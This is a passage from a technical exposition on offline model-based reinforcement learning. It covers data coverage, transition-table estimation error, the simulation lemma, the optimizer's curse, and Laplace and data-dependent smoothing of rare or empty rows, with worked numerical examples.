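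Their example has two states, each with a "stay" and a "leave" action. The reward per step is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, so the best policy stays in state 1 and leaves state 2. Staying always works, but leaving succeeds only occasionally. Suppose it succeeds once in a million attempts from state 1 and once in a hundred from state 2, and the log contains a million records of each action in state 1 and a hundred of each in state 2. With a probability of about 13%, the log contains no successful attempt to leave, so both actions appear to keep the learner in its current state. A learner might then choose to leave state 1 and stay in state 2. That policy eventually gets stuck in state 2, so its long-run average reward is 0 per step, compared with 1 for the best policy.

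With γ = 0.9 and a start in state 1, the same mistake would lower the total value of 10 by less than 0.0001, because the departure from state 1 is so far in the future. Under the average-reward criterion, it loses all of the reward. More records from state 1 don't solve the problem in general, since for any number of records there is an environment where leaving state 1 is even rarer. The learner needs to know how to get back to state 1, and that information is in the rows for state 2, where the optimal policy spends no time in the long run.

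Zurek and colleagues show that if the optimal policy takes at most T steps on average to reach some central state from anywhere, about T² records from each of these rows are enough, up to constants and logarithmic factors. In the example, T is 100, so T² is 10,000. This requirement barely changes as the target accuracy increases, and only the rows that the optimal policy keeps visiting need more and more records. Zurek and colleagues also prove that a number of records proportional to T can be too few.

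Many real logs consist of one long trajectory rather than a fixed number of records per state-action pair. In *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025) estimate a policy's average reward from such a trajectory without knowing the logging policy. Their estimate is the policy's lowest average reward among the environments that fit the log well enough. The probability that this estimate is too high falls at a chosen exponential rate as the log grows, and it is asymptotically the least conservative estimate with that guarantee.

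Their theory assumes irreducible chains, in which the process can get from every state to every other, so coverage is an assumption here too. Banerjee and colleagues' limit on return times plays a similar role. They describe the aim as a "Goldilocks principle", with no pair visited too often or too rarely. These results show that a learner can use dependent records without knowing the logging policy, but they don't provide a way to learn about pairs that the trajectory never reaches.

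### Predicting the next state and estimating every row

Rare rows cause difficulty even when there are no actions to choose. Hao, Orlitsky and Pichapati (2018), in *On Learning Markov Chains*, consider a chain with k states and a single trajectory of n observations, X₁ to X_n. One task is to predict the next state, which requires only the row for the current state X_n. Another is to estimate the entire transition table M well enough that even its worst row is accurate. With relative entropy D as the measure of error, the two risks are

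prediction risk = E[ D(M(X_n,·) ‖ M̂(X_n,·)) ]

estimation risk = max_i E[ D(M(i,·) ‖ M̂(i,·)) ]

Hao and colleagues derive how small each risk can be made for the worst-case chain. The prediction risk tends to zero as the number of observations n in the trajectory grows, but the estimation risk equals log k for every n, where k is the number of states. With 100 states, the estimation risk is 4.6.

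The value log k is exactly the worst-case risk of estimating a row with no data. Assigning probability 1/k to every next state gives a relative entropy of at most log k, with equality when the true row is deterministic. If any of the k deterministic rows could be the true one, no other estimate has a lower worst-case error. More data can't improve the worst case, because for a trajectory of any length there are chains that almost certainly never visit some state.

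The same empty row hardly affects prediction, because a state that is unlikely to appear anywhere in the trajectory is also unlikely to be the current one. In the extreme case of a chain that never moves, the next state is easy to predict even though the trajectory contains no information about any other row.

The original rate for prediction needed a correction. Hao and colleagues gave an upper bound of order k² log log n / n, but Han, Jana and Wu (2021), in *Optimal prediction of Markov chains with and without spectral gap*, point out that its proof implicitly assumes the chain forgets its past quickly enough. Without that assumption, they show that the best possible rate for three or more states is

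(k²/n) × log(n/k²)

up to constant factors, provided that k is at most of order √n. The log log n / n rate holds only for two states. For ten states, increasing n from 100,000 to a million reduces the corrected expression from 0.0069 to 0.0009. Prediction still gets easier with more data, only slightly more slowly than Hao and colleagues had thought, and the contrast with estimation remains. A smoothed version of the counts, averaged over different lengths of recent history, achieves the corrected rate.

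Estimation becomes possible once every state is sure to recur. If all transition probabilities exceed some positive limit and the rarest state takes up a long-run share π_min of the time, Hao and colleagues find a worst-row risk of at most about

(k − 1) / (2nπ_min)

for large n. This is the classical (S − 1)/(2N) for a single row, with N replaced by nπ_min, the number of records that the rarest row can expect. With 10 states, 100,000 observations and π_min = 0.001, the rarest row has about 100 records and the bound is 0.045. Hao and colleagues also consider a risk that weights each row by how often the chain visits it. That comes to about k(k − 1)/(2n), or 0.00045, however rare the rarest state is.

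A learner who only wants to predict what will happen under the logging policy can rely on this weighting, because the rows with few records are also the ones that it will seldom need. Choosing a different policy changes the weights but leaves the records where they were. If e(s,a) is the error of a row, the definition of C* gives

Σ d*(s,a) e(s,a) ≤ C* × Σ μ(s,a) e(s,a)

so the average error along the optimal policy's path is at most C* times the average error in the log. For other policies, C_all takes the place of C*.

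In the running example, the L1 errors of the maximum-likelihood rows are 0 for action 1 and 1.4 for action 2. The average error under the logging policy is 1.4/101, or about 0.014, so the table predicts outcomes under the clinic's routine very well. For a policy that always takes action 2, the average error is 1.4, 101 times as large. If the empty row for action 3 is filled with uniform probabilities, its error is 0.9, but it adds nothing to the average under the logging policy, however many routine decisions the clinic records.

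## How errors in the table become errors in value and policy

Errors in the transition probabilities lead to errors in the values. The size of the value error depends on which rows of the table are inaccurate, how often the policy uses them, and how much the possible next states differ in value. An exact formula gives this error for a policy fixed in advance. The error is harder to control when a planner chooses the policy using the same table, because the planner tends to pick actions whose logged outcomes happened to be better than those actions usually produce.

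### The simulation lemma

Take a policy that names one action for each state. Let P be the matrix of true probabilities of moving from one state to another under this policy, and P̂ the matrix of estimated ones. Let r be the list of known rewards, and V and V̂ the lists of true and estimated values. The Bellman equations are

V = r + γPV

V̂ = r + γP̂V̂

Subtracting the second from the first removes the rewards. Adding and subtracting γPV̂ then gives

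V − V̂ = γ(P − P̂)V̂ + γP(V − V̂)

The first term is the error from the next step, and the second is the error carried back from later steps. Moving the second term to the left and inverting the matrix I − γP, where I is the identity matrix, gives

V − V̂ = γ(I − γP)⁻¹(P − P̂)V̂

This identity is exact. To turn it into a bound, suppose that every row has an L1 error of at most ε. The estimated values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). Each row of P − P̂ adds up to zero, so subtracting the midpoint of that range from every value changes nothing, and the remainders are at most 1/(2(1 − γ)) in size. One step therefore contributes an error of at most γε/(2(1 − γ)). The inverse matrix equals I + γP + γ²P² + …, so it adds up the contributions of successive steps with weights 1, γ, γ² and so on, which total 1/(1 − γ). This gives the *simulation lemma*:

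|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) arises because a single wrong transition can affect all later rewards, and the other because a wrong transition can happen at every step. Errors in the rewards matter less, because the value is off by at most ε/(1 − γ) if each reward is off by at most ε. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes this difference.

The lemma goes back to work by Kearns and Singh on exploration, according to Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. They also show that it greatly overstates the error when γ is close to 1. The derivation allows the estimated table to misplace a share ε/2 of the probability at every step, so after many steps the total exceeds all the probability there is. In fact, the true and estimated distributions over states still have at least (1 − ε/2)^t of their probability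 in common after t steps. Using this, Lobel and Parr obtain the bound

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

No smaller bound is possible. In their example, the true process stays forever in a state with reward 1, but the estimated table gives it probability ε/2 at each step of moving to a state with no reward, which it never leaves. The error in the value then equals the bound.

| γ | Largest possible value | Row error ε | Simulation lemma | Lobel and Parr's bound |
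|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 |

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the lemma's bound is useless because it exceeds 100, the largest possible error in any value. The tighter bound helps little, since it still allows an error of 83. For very small ε the two bounds agree, so better analysis can't remove the factor 1/(1 − γ)² in general.

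### Which rows matter for a policy

The lemma assumes that every row is as bad as the worst one. The exact identity is more informative. For a process that starts in s₀, it becomes

V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀) = γ/(1 − γ) × Σ_(s,a) d^π(s,a) Σ_s' [P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)] V̂^π(s')

The inner sum is the error that one row causes in the average value of the next state. The outer sum weights these errors by d^π, the occupancy of the policy under evaluation. Errors in rows that the policy never uses have no effect. An error that only moves probability between next states of equal estimated value also has no effect, however large it is in L1 distance.

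In the running example, take the policy that always chooses action 2. The true row is 0.3 and 0.7, the maximum-likelihood row is 1 and 0, and the two end states are worth 10 and 0, so the inner sum is −0.7 × 10 = −7. The policy spends 0.1 of its discounted time in the decision state, so the value error is 9 × 0.1 × (−7) = −6.3, which equals the true value of 2.7 minus the estimate of 9. With ε = 1.4, the lemma allows an error of up to 63, because its bound also covers cases where the mistake recurs at every step.

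*The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* also proves a mirror image of the identity, with the estimated occupancy and the true values. This version is convenient in proofs because the true values of a fixed policy don't depend on the log. Jamieson uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, for such fixed lists of values. With N independent records of a pair, the estimated average value of the next state is, with probability 1 − δ, wrong by at most

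(range of the values) × √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

The error bound for the average next-state value doesn't depend on the number of possible next states. For a row with 100 next states, about 740 records are enough to estimate this average within 5% of the range of values with 95% probability. An L1 error of 0.1 in the row would guarantee the same accuracy, but bringing the bound on the average L1 error down to 0.1 takes about 10,000 records. Evaluating one policy can therefore require much less data than estimating its rows.

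The records still have to be in the rows that the policy uses. If a state-action pair is 100 times rarer in the log than under the policy, its row has a hundredth of the records it would have in an equally long log collected with that policy, and its typical error is ten times as large. The survey gives a second version of the simulation lemma, whose two terms measure the table's error on the logged data and how far the policy under evaluation departs from the one that collected the data.

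### Noise and bias for a fixed policy

Worst-case bounds don't say how far off an estimated value typically is. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, derived approximations for its variance and bias, assuming that every pair has records. For a policy with one action per state and known rewards, their variance formula reduces to

Var V̂(s₀) ≈ (γ/(1 − γ))² Σ_s d(s)² σ²(s) / N(s)

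where d(s) is the occupancy of state s, N(s) is the number of records of the policy's action there, and σ²(s) is the variance of the next state's true value. A row adds a lot of noise if the policy uses it often, the log has few records of it, and its outcomes differ greatly in value.

In the example, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.44 around the true value of 5.4 for action 1, and 4.1 around the true value of 2.7 for action 2. Both figures use the true probabilities, which a learner doesn't have. Mannor and colleagues replace them with estimates, which again gives action 2 a misleading standard deviation of zero. The method needs enough records to show how variable the outcomes are.

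Estimated values can also be biased, even though each row is unbiased when its count is fixed in advance, because the matrix inverse is not linear in the table. If the process can return to a state, an error in that state's row affects the value several times. Suppose a state gives a reward of 1, and at each step the process stays there with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves permanently to a state with no reward. With γ = 0.9, the first state's value is 1/(1 − 0.45), or about 1.82. With ten records, the estimated value is too high by about 0.16 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.68. With 1,000 records, the bias falls to 0.0012 and the standard deviation to 0.047.

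If the counts of all pairs grow at similar rates, then once they are large, the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N and the standard deviation shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N. Noise is therefore usually the larger problem, and *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004), the earlier conference paper, concluded that correcting the bias isn't useful. In the running example, the estimated value of a fixed policy has no such bias, because the process never returns to the decision state.

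Mannor and colleagues tested the formulas on records from a mail-order company that had to decide which customers should receive each catalogue. The data contained 164 million observations of 1.72 million customers. The 64 states described how recently and how often customers had bought and how much they had spent, and the two actions were to mail or not to mail. The researchers treated the table from the full data as the truth, split the data into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each, and estimated the value of the company's existing policy from each part, with γ = 0.98.

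The full data gave an average value of $28.54 per customer. The 250 estimates averaged $28.65, so the bias was negligible, but their standard deviation was $0.97. 95% of them fell between $26.59 and $30.49, which is a wide range for a business decision, even though each part had about 10,000 observations per state. The calculated error bars were accurate, as the value from the full data fell within two standard deviations of the estimate in about 95% of cases. At γ = 0.996, that share dropped to about 92%.

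In a related test with parts of about 1.6 million observations, the noise was 3.6% of the value at γ = 0.5 and 3.3% at γ = 0.98. Over the same range, the simulation lemma's bound grows almost fiftyfold as a share of the largest possible value, so the worst case was evidently far from typical here. The comparison is imperfect because the company's rewards were also estimated, and errors in those estimates account for part of the noise at every γ.

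### When the planner chooses the policy

Plug-in planning adds a second difficulty. Write π* for the optimal policy and π̂ for the one that looks best in the estimated table. The loss from using π̂ splits into three parts:

V^π* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂)

The middle part can't be positive, because π̂ has the highest estimated value. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the table underestimates the optimal policy's value plus the amount by which it overestimates the value of π̂. Lobel and Parr note that this sum is at most twice the simulation bound. With γ = 0.9 and the original lemma, twice the bound is 90ε.

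In the running example, the table has the correct value of 5.4 for action 1, so the first part is 0. The middle part is 5.4 − 9 = −3.6, and the last is 9 − 2.7 = 6.3. The three parts add up to a loss of 2.7, half of the attainable value, and all of it comes from overestimating the chosen action.

Jamieson proves a corresponding bound for tasks of H steps, where each step t has its own table and its own records:

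loss ≤ 2 Σ_t Σ_(s,a) [w*_t(s,a) + ŵ_t(s,a)] × H√(ln(8SAH/δ) / (2N_t(s,a)))

Here w*_t(s,a) and ŵ_t(s,a) are the probabilities that the optimal policy and the chosen policy visit the pair (s,a) at step t. The chosen policy depends on the log, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to its values. Keeping separate records for each step solves this, because the policy's values after step t depend only on records from later steps, which are independent of the records for step t.

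Good coverage of the optimal policy makes the w* terms small. The ŵ terms are harder to control because nobody knows before planning which state-action pairs the chosen policy will visit, so keeping them small requires good coverage of every policy the planner might choose. Jamieson shows that penalizing pairs with little data removes the ŵ terms from the bound. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, likewise need the log to cover only the policy they compare against.

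*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) describes the same asymmetry for any choice based on estimated values. The loss is small if at least one good option isn't badly underestimated and no option is badly overestimated. Adding expert data helps with the first condition but not the second, so plug-in planning can fail even with almost unlimited data from a near-optimal policy.

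Buckman and colleagues argue that such failures should be common in practice. Most realistic problems have vastly more bad policies than good ones, and a log contains little data about most of them. Some bad policies will therefore look excellent by chance, and the planner will probably choose one of these. The argument is plausible for large problems with narrow logs, but it depends on most policies having few relevant records. The catalogue problem is very different, with only 64 states, two actions and millions of observations.

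### Why the chosen policy looks too good

Over many logs, the estimated value of action 2 is 9 in three logs out of ten and 0 in the rest, so it averages 2.7, the true value. But the planner chooses action 2 only when the estimate is 9, so it overestimates the value by 6.3 every time it chooses this action.

Suppose action 1 keeps its estimate of 5.4 and the empty row for action 3 gets a value of zero. Across many such logs, the planner's estimated value averages 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 5.4 = 6.48, but the value it actually obtains averages 0.3 × 2.7 + 0.7 × 5.4 = 4.59. Always taking action 1 would give 5.4.

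This gets worse as the number of actions grows. With ten actions like action 2, each tried once, the probability that at least one looks perfect is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The planner's predicted value averages 8.9, but the value it obtains averages about 2.8. With ten records of each action, the chance that any of them looks better than action 1 falls to about 10%, and with twenty it falls to about 1.3%.

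In decision analysis this effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. It doesn't require rare actions or unequal amounts of data. Mannor and colleagues illustrate it with two actions whose rewards both average zero. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation 1/√n, the higher of the two estimates is too high by about 0.56/√n on average. With ten equally good actions, the figure is about 1.54/√n. Since the actions are equally good, choosing any of them loses no reward, but the planner's estimate of that reward is still too high on average.

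In longer tasks, the error spreads to other states, because the Bellman equation carries an inflated value back to every state from which the process can reach it. Suppose an earlier state offers a choice between a well-recorded option worth 6 and a certain move to the decision state of the running example. That move is really worth at most 0.9 × 5.4 = 4.86, but the estimated table values it at 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The planner therefore gives up the option worth 6, then takes action 2, and ends up with 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.43, so one lucky record has caused bad decisions in two states. This is also a reason to consider shorter planning horizons when records are scarce.

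Mannor and colleagues measured the effect in the catalogue data. They computed the best mailing policy from a calibration sample and evaluated it with a table estimated from the remaining data. When the calibration sample was 1% of the data, or about 1.6 million observations, its estimate of the policy's value was too high by about 6.3% of the optimal policy's value. With a 20% sample and γ = 0.98, the excess was about 1.6%, and the chosen policy earned about 0.9% less than the best one. The best policy on the full data was worth $33.59 per customer, compared with $28.54 for the company's existing policy. With this much data, the loss from optimising on an imperfect table was small compared with the possible gain.

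A separate validation sample removes the upward bias from the reported value, provided that its errors are independent of those in the calibration sample. It doesn't improve the chosen policy, and Mannor and colleagues say they have no solution to that problem. Splitting the log also leaves fewer records for choosing the policy. It wouldn't work for action 2, which has only one record, because either the planner or the validator would have no data on that action.

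### Poor tables with good plans, and the reverse

A planner can still choose the best action from an inaccurate table, as long as that action has the highest estimated value. Suppose a table for the running example gives actions 1, 2 and 3 success probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, when the true ones are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.05. Every row is wrong, and the estimated value of action 1 is 1.8 instead of 5.4. But the planner still chooses action 1, so the errors don't reduce the true value of its policy.

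The usual measure of a table's accuracy is its average L1 error under the logging policy, which is about 0.014 for the maximum-likelihood table and about 0.8 for the pessimistic table above. But a planner using the maximum-likelihood table chooses action 2 and loses half the attainable value.

Since more refined analysis can't improve the simulation bound much, *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) suggests changing the objective used to fit the model. Fitting the model with decisions in mind could make better use of the available records, but no objective can recover the true success rate of action 2 from one record.

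If every row is accurate, the loss is limited. In a single decision, the planner chooses the wrong action only if the errors in two estimated values differ by at least the true gap between the actions. In the poor-routine variant, action 1 is worth 0.9 more than action 2, so overestimating action 2's success probability by a little more than 0.1 makes the planner choose action 2 and lose 0.9 in value. In the original problem, the wrong choice loses 2.7 but requires an error of more than 0.3. An error that large is very unlikely with 100 records of action 2, but with a single record it occurs in three logs out of ten.

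## Laplace smoothing as an estimate of a row

Maximum-likelihood estimation assigns probability 1 to an outcome observed in a single trial, and it gives no estimate for an action that never occurs in the log. The oldest remedy, Laplace smoothing, adds a constant to every count before dividing. This keeps every probability above zero and pulls rows with few records towards a uniform distribution, while rows with many records hardly change.

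### Adding a constant to every count

With a constant α > 0 and S possible next states, *add-α smoothing* gives

P̂_α(s'|s,a) = (N(s,a,s') + α) / (N(s,a) + αS)

The term αS in the denominator makes the row add up to 1. Mourtada traces the case α = 1, for two outcomes, to Laplace's treatise on probability. Laplace's *rule of succession* estimates the chance of another success as (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k successes in n trials. Laplace derived it by assuming that all success probabilities were equally likely beforehand.

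For a row with records, the formula is a weighted average of the observed frequencies and the uniform row:

P̂_α(s'|s,a) = (1 − w) × N(s,a,s')/N(s,a) + w × 1/S, where w = αS / (N(s,a) + αS)

Smoothing therefore has the same effect as adding αS records spread evenly over the next states. The observed frequencies and the uniform distribution have equal weight when the row has αS real records. With many more records, the uniform distribution's weight w shrinks in proportion to 1/N, faster than the 1/√N sampling error of the frequencies.

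In the running example S is 2, and the table shows the estimated chance of a good end.

| α | Action 1 (60 of 100) | Action 2 (1 of 1) | Action 3 (no records) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (maximum likelihood) | 0.600 | 1.000 | undefined |
| 1/2 | 0.599 | 0.750 | 0.500 |
| 3/4 | 0.599 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| True chance | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.050 |

Smoothing moves the entry for action 2 in the right direction, but it stays above the entry for action 1 for all three constants. For action 3, whose row is empty, every positive α gives 1/2, the same as the uniform-row convention.

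The constant 1/2 comes from Krichevsky and Trofimov (1981) and suits a forecaster who must assign probabilities to each record before seeing it. Such forecasts are usually scored by *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome. In the worst case, the best forecaster's total loss over N records exceeds that of the best fixed row, chosen in hindsight, by about ((S − 1)/2) × log N. The constant 1/2 achieves this, according to *Nearly Minimax Discrete Distribution Estimation in Kullback-Leibler Divergence with High Probability* (van der Hoeven, Olkhovskaia and van Erven, 2025).

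A table built from a fixed log has a different aim, which is to give one good estimate after all N records. For this, Hao and colleagues cite a variant of the add-3/4 rule as having the best worst-case performance when N is large. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) explains that the constant this variant adds to a next state's count depends on how often that state has occurred.

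Neural networks can also learn add-α smoothing. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025), in *From Markov to Laplace*, trained models to predict the next symbol in sequences from randomly generated Markov chains. A single layer of Mamba, an alternative to the transformer architecture, closely reproduced the add-α estimates. Two-layer transformers did so less exactly, and single-layer ones failed. The value of α matched the distribution used to generate the chains, since that value gives the best average predictions for them.

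### Guarantees in relative entropy

Smoothing leaves no zeros in a row, so its relative entropy stays finite. With α = 1 and N independent records, the expected value has a bound that holds whatever the true row is:

E[D(P ‖ P̂₁)] ≤ log(1 + (S − 1)/(N + 1))

Mourtada gives this bound and uses the kind of leave-one-out argument that proves it. Suppose there is one more record, with outcome j, and let n_j be the number of times j occurs in the first N records. The expected relative entropy is the smoothed row's expected log loss on the extra record minus the true row's.

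The frequencies in all N + 1 records fit those records at least as well as the true row does, so by symmetry their expected loss on the extra record is no higher than the true row's. The smoothed row's expected excess loss over the true row is therefore at most its expected excess over these frequencies. The smoothed row gives j the probability (n_j + 1)/(N + S), and the frequencies give it (n_j + 1)/(N + 1). The numerators cancel, so the difference in loss is always log((N + S)/(N + 1)), which is the bound.

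A deterministic row attains the bound. Its only next state gets probability (N + 1)/(N + S), and the relative entropy is the negative logarithm of that probability.

For an empty row, N = 0 and the bound is log S, the same worst-case error that Hao and colleagues found for unvisited states. Smoothing fills the row with valid probabilities but adds no information about it. For action 3, the bound is log 2, or 0.69, and the actual relative entropy is 0.49. One record would lower the bound to 0.41, and a hundred would lower it to 0.01. In the example's log, the relative entropy for action 2 is 0.28 with the smoothed row and infinite with the maximum-likelihood row.

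For large N, Laplace's bound is about (S − 1)/N. Van der Hoeven and colleagues compare this with the best achievable worst-case error, (S − 1)/(2N), which the variant with count-dependent constants reaches. Choosing better constants can therefore at most halve the worst-case error in a well-recorded row.

An average can also hide a few logs with very large errors. Mourtada proves that, for N ≥ 12 and δ between e^(−N/6) and e^(−2), Laplace's rule has a relative entropy below

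110,000 × [S + log(1/δ) × log log(1/δ)] / N

with probability at least 1 − 4δ. The constant is far too large for practical error bars. With 100 next states and δ = 0.01, a row would need about 12 million records to bring the bound down to 1. The result is useful for its form, because S and the term for confidence are added together. In the best earlier bound for Laplace's rule, the confidence term was multiplied by √S.

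For a fixed row, as the number of records N grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate has an error of at most about [S + 2 log(1/δ)]/N with probability 1 − δ. The bound for Laplace smoothing has an extra factor of log log(1/δ), and Mourtada shows that better analysis cannot remove it. For rows with at least 4,000 possible next states, no estimator can avoid this factor if, like Laplace smoothing, it can reach an error of order S/N on every row without being tuned to δ. The proof covers only very small δ, below about one in nine million for Laplace smoothing, so the factor matters little at ordinary confidence levels.

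A user who fixes δ in advance can choose the constant accordingly:

α = max{1, log(1/δ)/S}

The bound then becomes 110,000 × [S + log S × log(1/δ)]/N, again with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For δ = 0.05, this α is 1.5 in a row with two next states and 1 in any row with three or more, so in most tables the formula gives Laplace's rule. Van der Hoeven and colleagues independently found that no constant chosen without regard to δ can achieve this rate.

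The remaining factor, log S, affects every estimator. Mourtada's argument for this compares a deterministic row with one that occasionally leads to another state. Suppose there are 1,001 possible next states, and all 1,000 records lead to the first. The true row may be deterministic, or it may lead to one of the other states with probability 0.0046. In the second case, a log of 1,000 records would still show only the first state about 1% of the time. That log would be identical to one from the deterministic row, so it couldn't show which other state is possible.

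An estimator that sets aside a probability of 0.0046 for the other 1,000 states has to divide it among them. If the row isn't deterministic, the estimator's error is 0.0046 × log 1,000, or about 0.032. Setting aside ten times as much raises this error to 0.063 and also makes the error for a deterministic row ten times as large. Setting aside a tenth as much raises the error for the non-deterministic row to 0.038. Knowing which state should get the probability would avoid the factor of log 1,000, but the logged data don't contain that information. Mourtada uses this to derive a lower bound of [S + log S × log(1/δ)]/(5,000N) for S ≥ 5,000, which matches the upper bound apart from the constant.

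The difficulty comes only from next states with very small probabilities. Van der Hoeven and colleagues prove that plain observed frequencies reach the ideal rate, up to a constant, if every next state has probability at least 32 log(S/δ)/N. With 100 equally likely next states and δ = 0.05, this takes about 24,000 records. A learner can't check the condition, since a next state with a tiny probability may be absent from the log. They therefore propose smoothing only the next states that are rare in the first half of the records, which avoids distorting the estimates for well-recorded ones.

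### Large tables with few possible transitions

Laplace's rule has good guarantees over all possible rows, but it performs badly on the rows that many large tables contain. Suppose there are 1,000 states and an action always leads to the same next state. After 20 records, α = 1 gives that state a probability of 21/1,020, or about 2%. The other 98% goes to 999 states that never followed the action. The correct entry reaches 95% only after about 19,000 records.

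With α = 1/1000, the same 20 records give an estimate of 20.001/21, or about 95%, because the extra counts now add up to one record instead of a thousand. The relative entropy falls from 3.88 to 0.05.

A fixed small constant would be a poor choice for rows with many possible outcomes, so Mourtada lets the records determine it. If D different next states appear in the row's records, the rule is

α = D/S

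The total added count is then D. The deterministic row has D = 1, so its constant is 1/1000. A row in which every next state has appeared gets Laplace's constant. An empty row has D = 0, and the formula again gives 0/0, so this rule still needs a convention for action 3. For action 2, the rule gives α = 1/2 and an entry of 0.75.

Mourtada's guarantee for this rule depends on two measures of a row's size. The *effective support size* s is the sum of min(Np, 1) over all next states, where p is the true probability of each. It is close to the number of different next states that N records would show. The *effective missing support size* s° mainly counts next states with probabilities near 1/N, which the records could easily miss. The expected relative entropy is at most

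[2.4s + 2s° log(eS/s°)] / (N + 1)

with s° calculated for N/2 records. For the deterministic row with 20 records this is about 0.11, compared with 3.88 for Laplace's rule. Only the next states that are likely to be missing carry the logarithmic factor, because the records already identify the others.

This matters especially when several variables describe each state. Ten variables with ten values each give 10¹⁰ states, and Laplace's rule would need a comparable number of records in each row. *Uniform Discrete Diffusion Models are Minimax Optimal for Estimating Distributions* (2026) applies Mourtada's data-dependent rule to spaces of this kind. It proves an error of order s log(eS/s)/N and shows that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. For an effective support of s = 100 among S = 10¹⁰ states, s log(eS/s) is about 1,900.

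The logarithmic factor comes from not knowing the *support*, the set of next states with positive probability. If a learner knows that only s particular next states are possible, Laplace's rule on those states has an error of about s/N. If it knows only that at most s of the S states are possible, Mourtada shows that for any estimator there is a row on which the error is at least s log(eS/s)/(300N), with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−s/35). This result requires s ≤ N and s ≤ S/55. The factor log(eS/s) is 5.6 for 10 possible next states among 1,000.

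In many problems, physics or the rules of the task partly determine which next states are possible. For example, a robot on a grid of 1,000 cells may only be able to stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells. If all 20 records show the same move, smoothing over those five cells with α = 1 gives that move a probability of 21/25, or 84%. The bound on the expected relative entropy falls to log(1 + 4/21), or 0.17.

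The running example uses such a restriction. If the learner also allowed a return to the decision state, then with α = 1 the estimated probabilities for action 2 would be 1/2 for the good end and 1/4 for each of the other two states. For action 3, they would be 1/3 for each of the three states. The list of possible next states therefore affects the estimates most in the rows with the fewest records.

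Listing too many next states puts probability on some that cannot occur, but omitting a possible one sets its probability back to zero. If the robot can also slip diagonally and the list omits this, the estimated probability of a diagonal slip stays at zero until somebody notices one in the log. It seems safer to include doubtful next states and use a smaller α than to leave them out.

### How much probability the records miss

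The *missing mass* of a row is the total true probability of next states that don't appear in its records. After N independent records, its expected value is Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) × (1 − P(s'|s,a))^N. The maximum-likelihood table gives these unseen next states zero probability.

The *Good-Turing estimate*, which Mourtada traces to work by Good in 1953, is a classical estimate of the missing mass. It is the number of next states seen exactly once, divided by N. Its expected value is the expected missing mass after N − 1 records, so it is nearly unbiased even when the number of possible next states is unknown.

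Suppose a row has 100 records and 1,000 possible next states, of which 20 have appeared, eight of them once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass, the total probability of the unseen states, is 8%. Laplace's rule would give the 980 unseen states 89% of the probability, and Mourtada's data-dependent rule would give them 16%. The Good-Turing estimate therefore suggests that α = 1 is much too large here. But it doesn't show how to divide the probability among the unseen states, which matters for planning if some of them are much worse than others.

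The Good-Turing estimate is also crude when records are few. It is undefined with no records, and after a single record it is always 1, whereas the true missing mass for action 2 is 0.7.

The same estimate applies to the actions in a log. In the running example, one action occurs once in 101 decisions, so the estimated probability that the logging policy takes an action not yet recorded is 1/101, or about 1%. The true probability is zero, because the policy never takes action 3. Even a correct estimate would describe only how the logging policy chooses actions, not where action 3 leads.

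There are also upper bounds on the missing mass. Mourtada quotes one by McAllester and Ortiz, under which the missing mass exceeds its expected value by more than √(log(1/δ)/N) with probability at most δ. For 100 records and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.17. Mourtada's own bound has a margin of about 6,800 log(1/δ)/N, which shrinks much faster as N grows. At δ = 0.05, however, it is the smaller of the two only when a row has more than 100 million records.

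### Which properties of a chain survive smoothing

Errors in single rows can add up to large errors in predictions of what a process eventually does. Suppose a machine fails with probability 0.001 at each step, and a log of 100 steps contains no failure, as about 90% of such logs would. According to the maximum-likelihood table, the machine never fails. With α = 1, the estimated chance of failure per step is 1/102, so the smoothed table correctly implies that the machine will eventually fail, but it predicts a failure after 102 steps on average instead of 1,000.

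Model checking tests whether a system meets a formal specification. Researchers in this field have worked out which properties of a Markov chain a smoothed table can guarantee. Their results also apply to a decision process once a policy is fixed. The researchers assume the learner knows which transitions are possible and smooths only over those, so the learned chain has zeros in exactly the same places as the true one.

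Take the probability of eventually reaching some target state. Let η be the largest L1 error of any row. From each state that can still reach the target, consider the chance that within ℓ steps the process either arrives there or moves to a state from which it no longer can. If this chance is at least c in the true chain, the error in the probability of reaching the target is less than

ℓη / c

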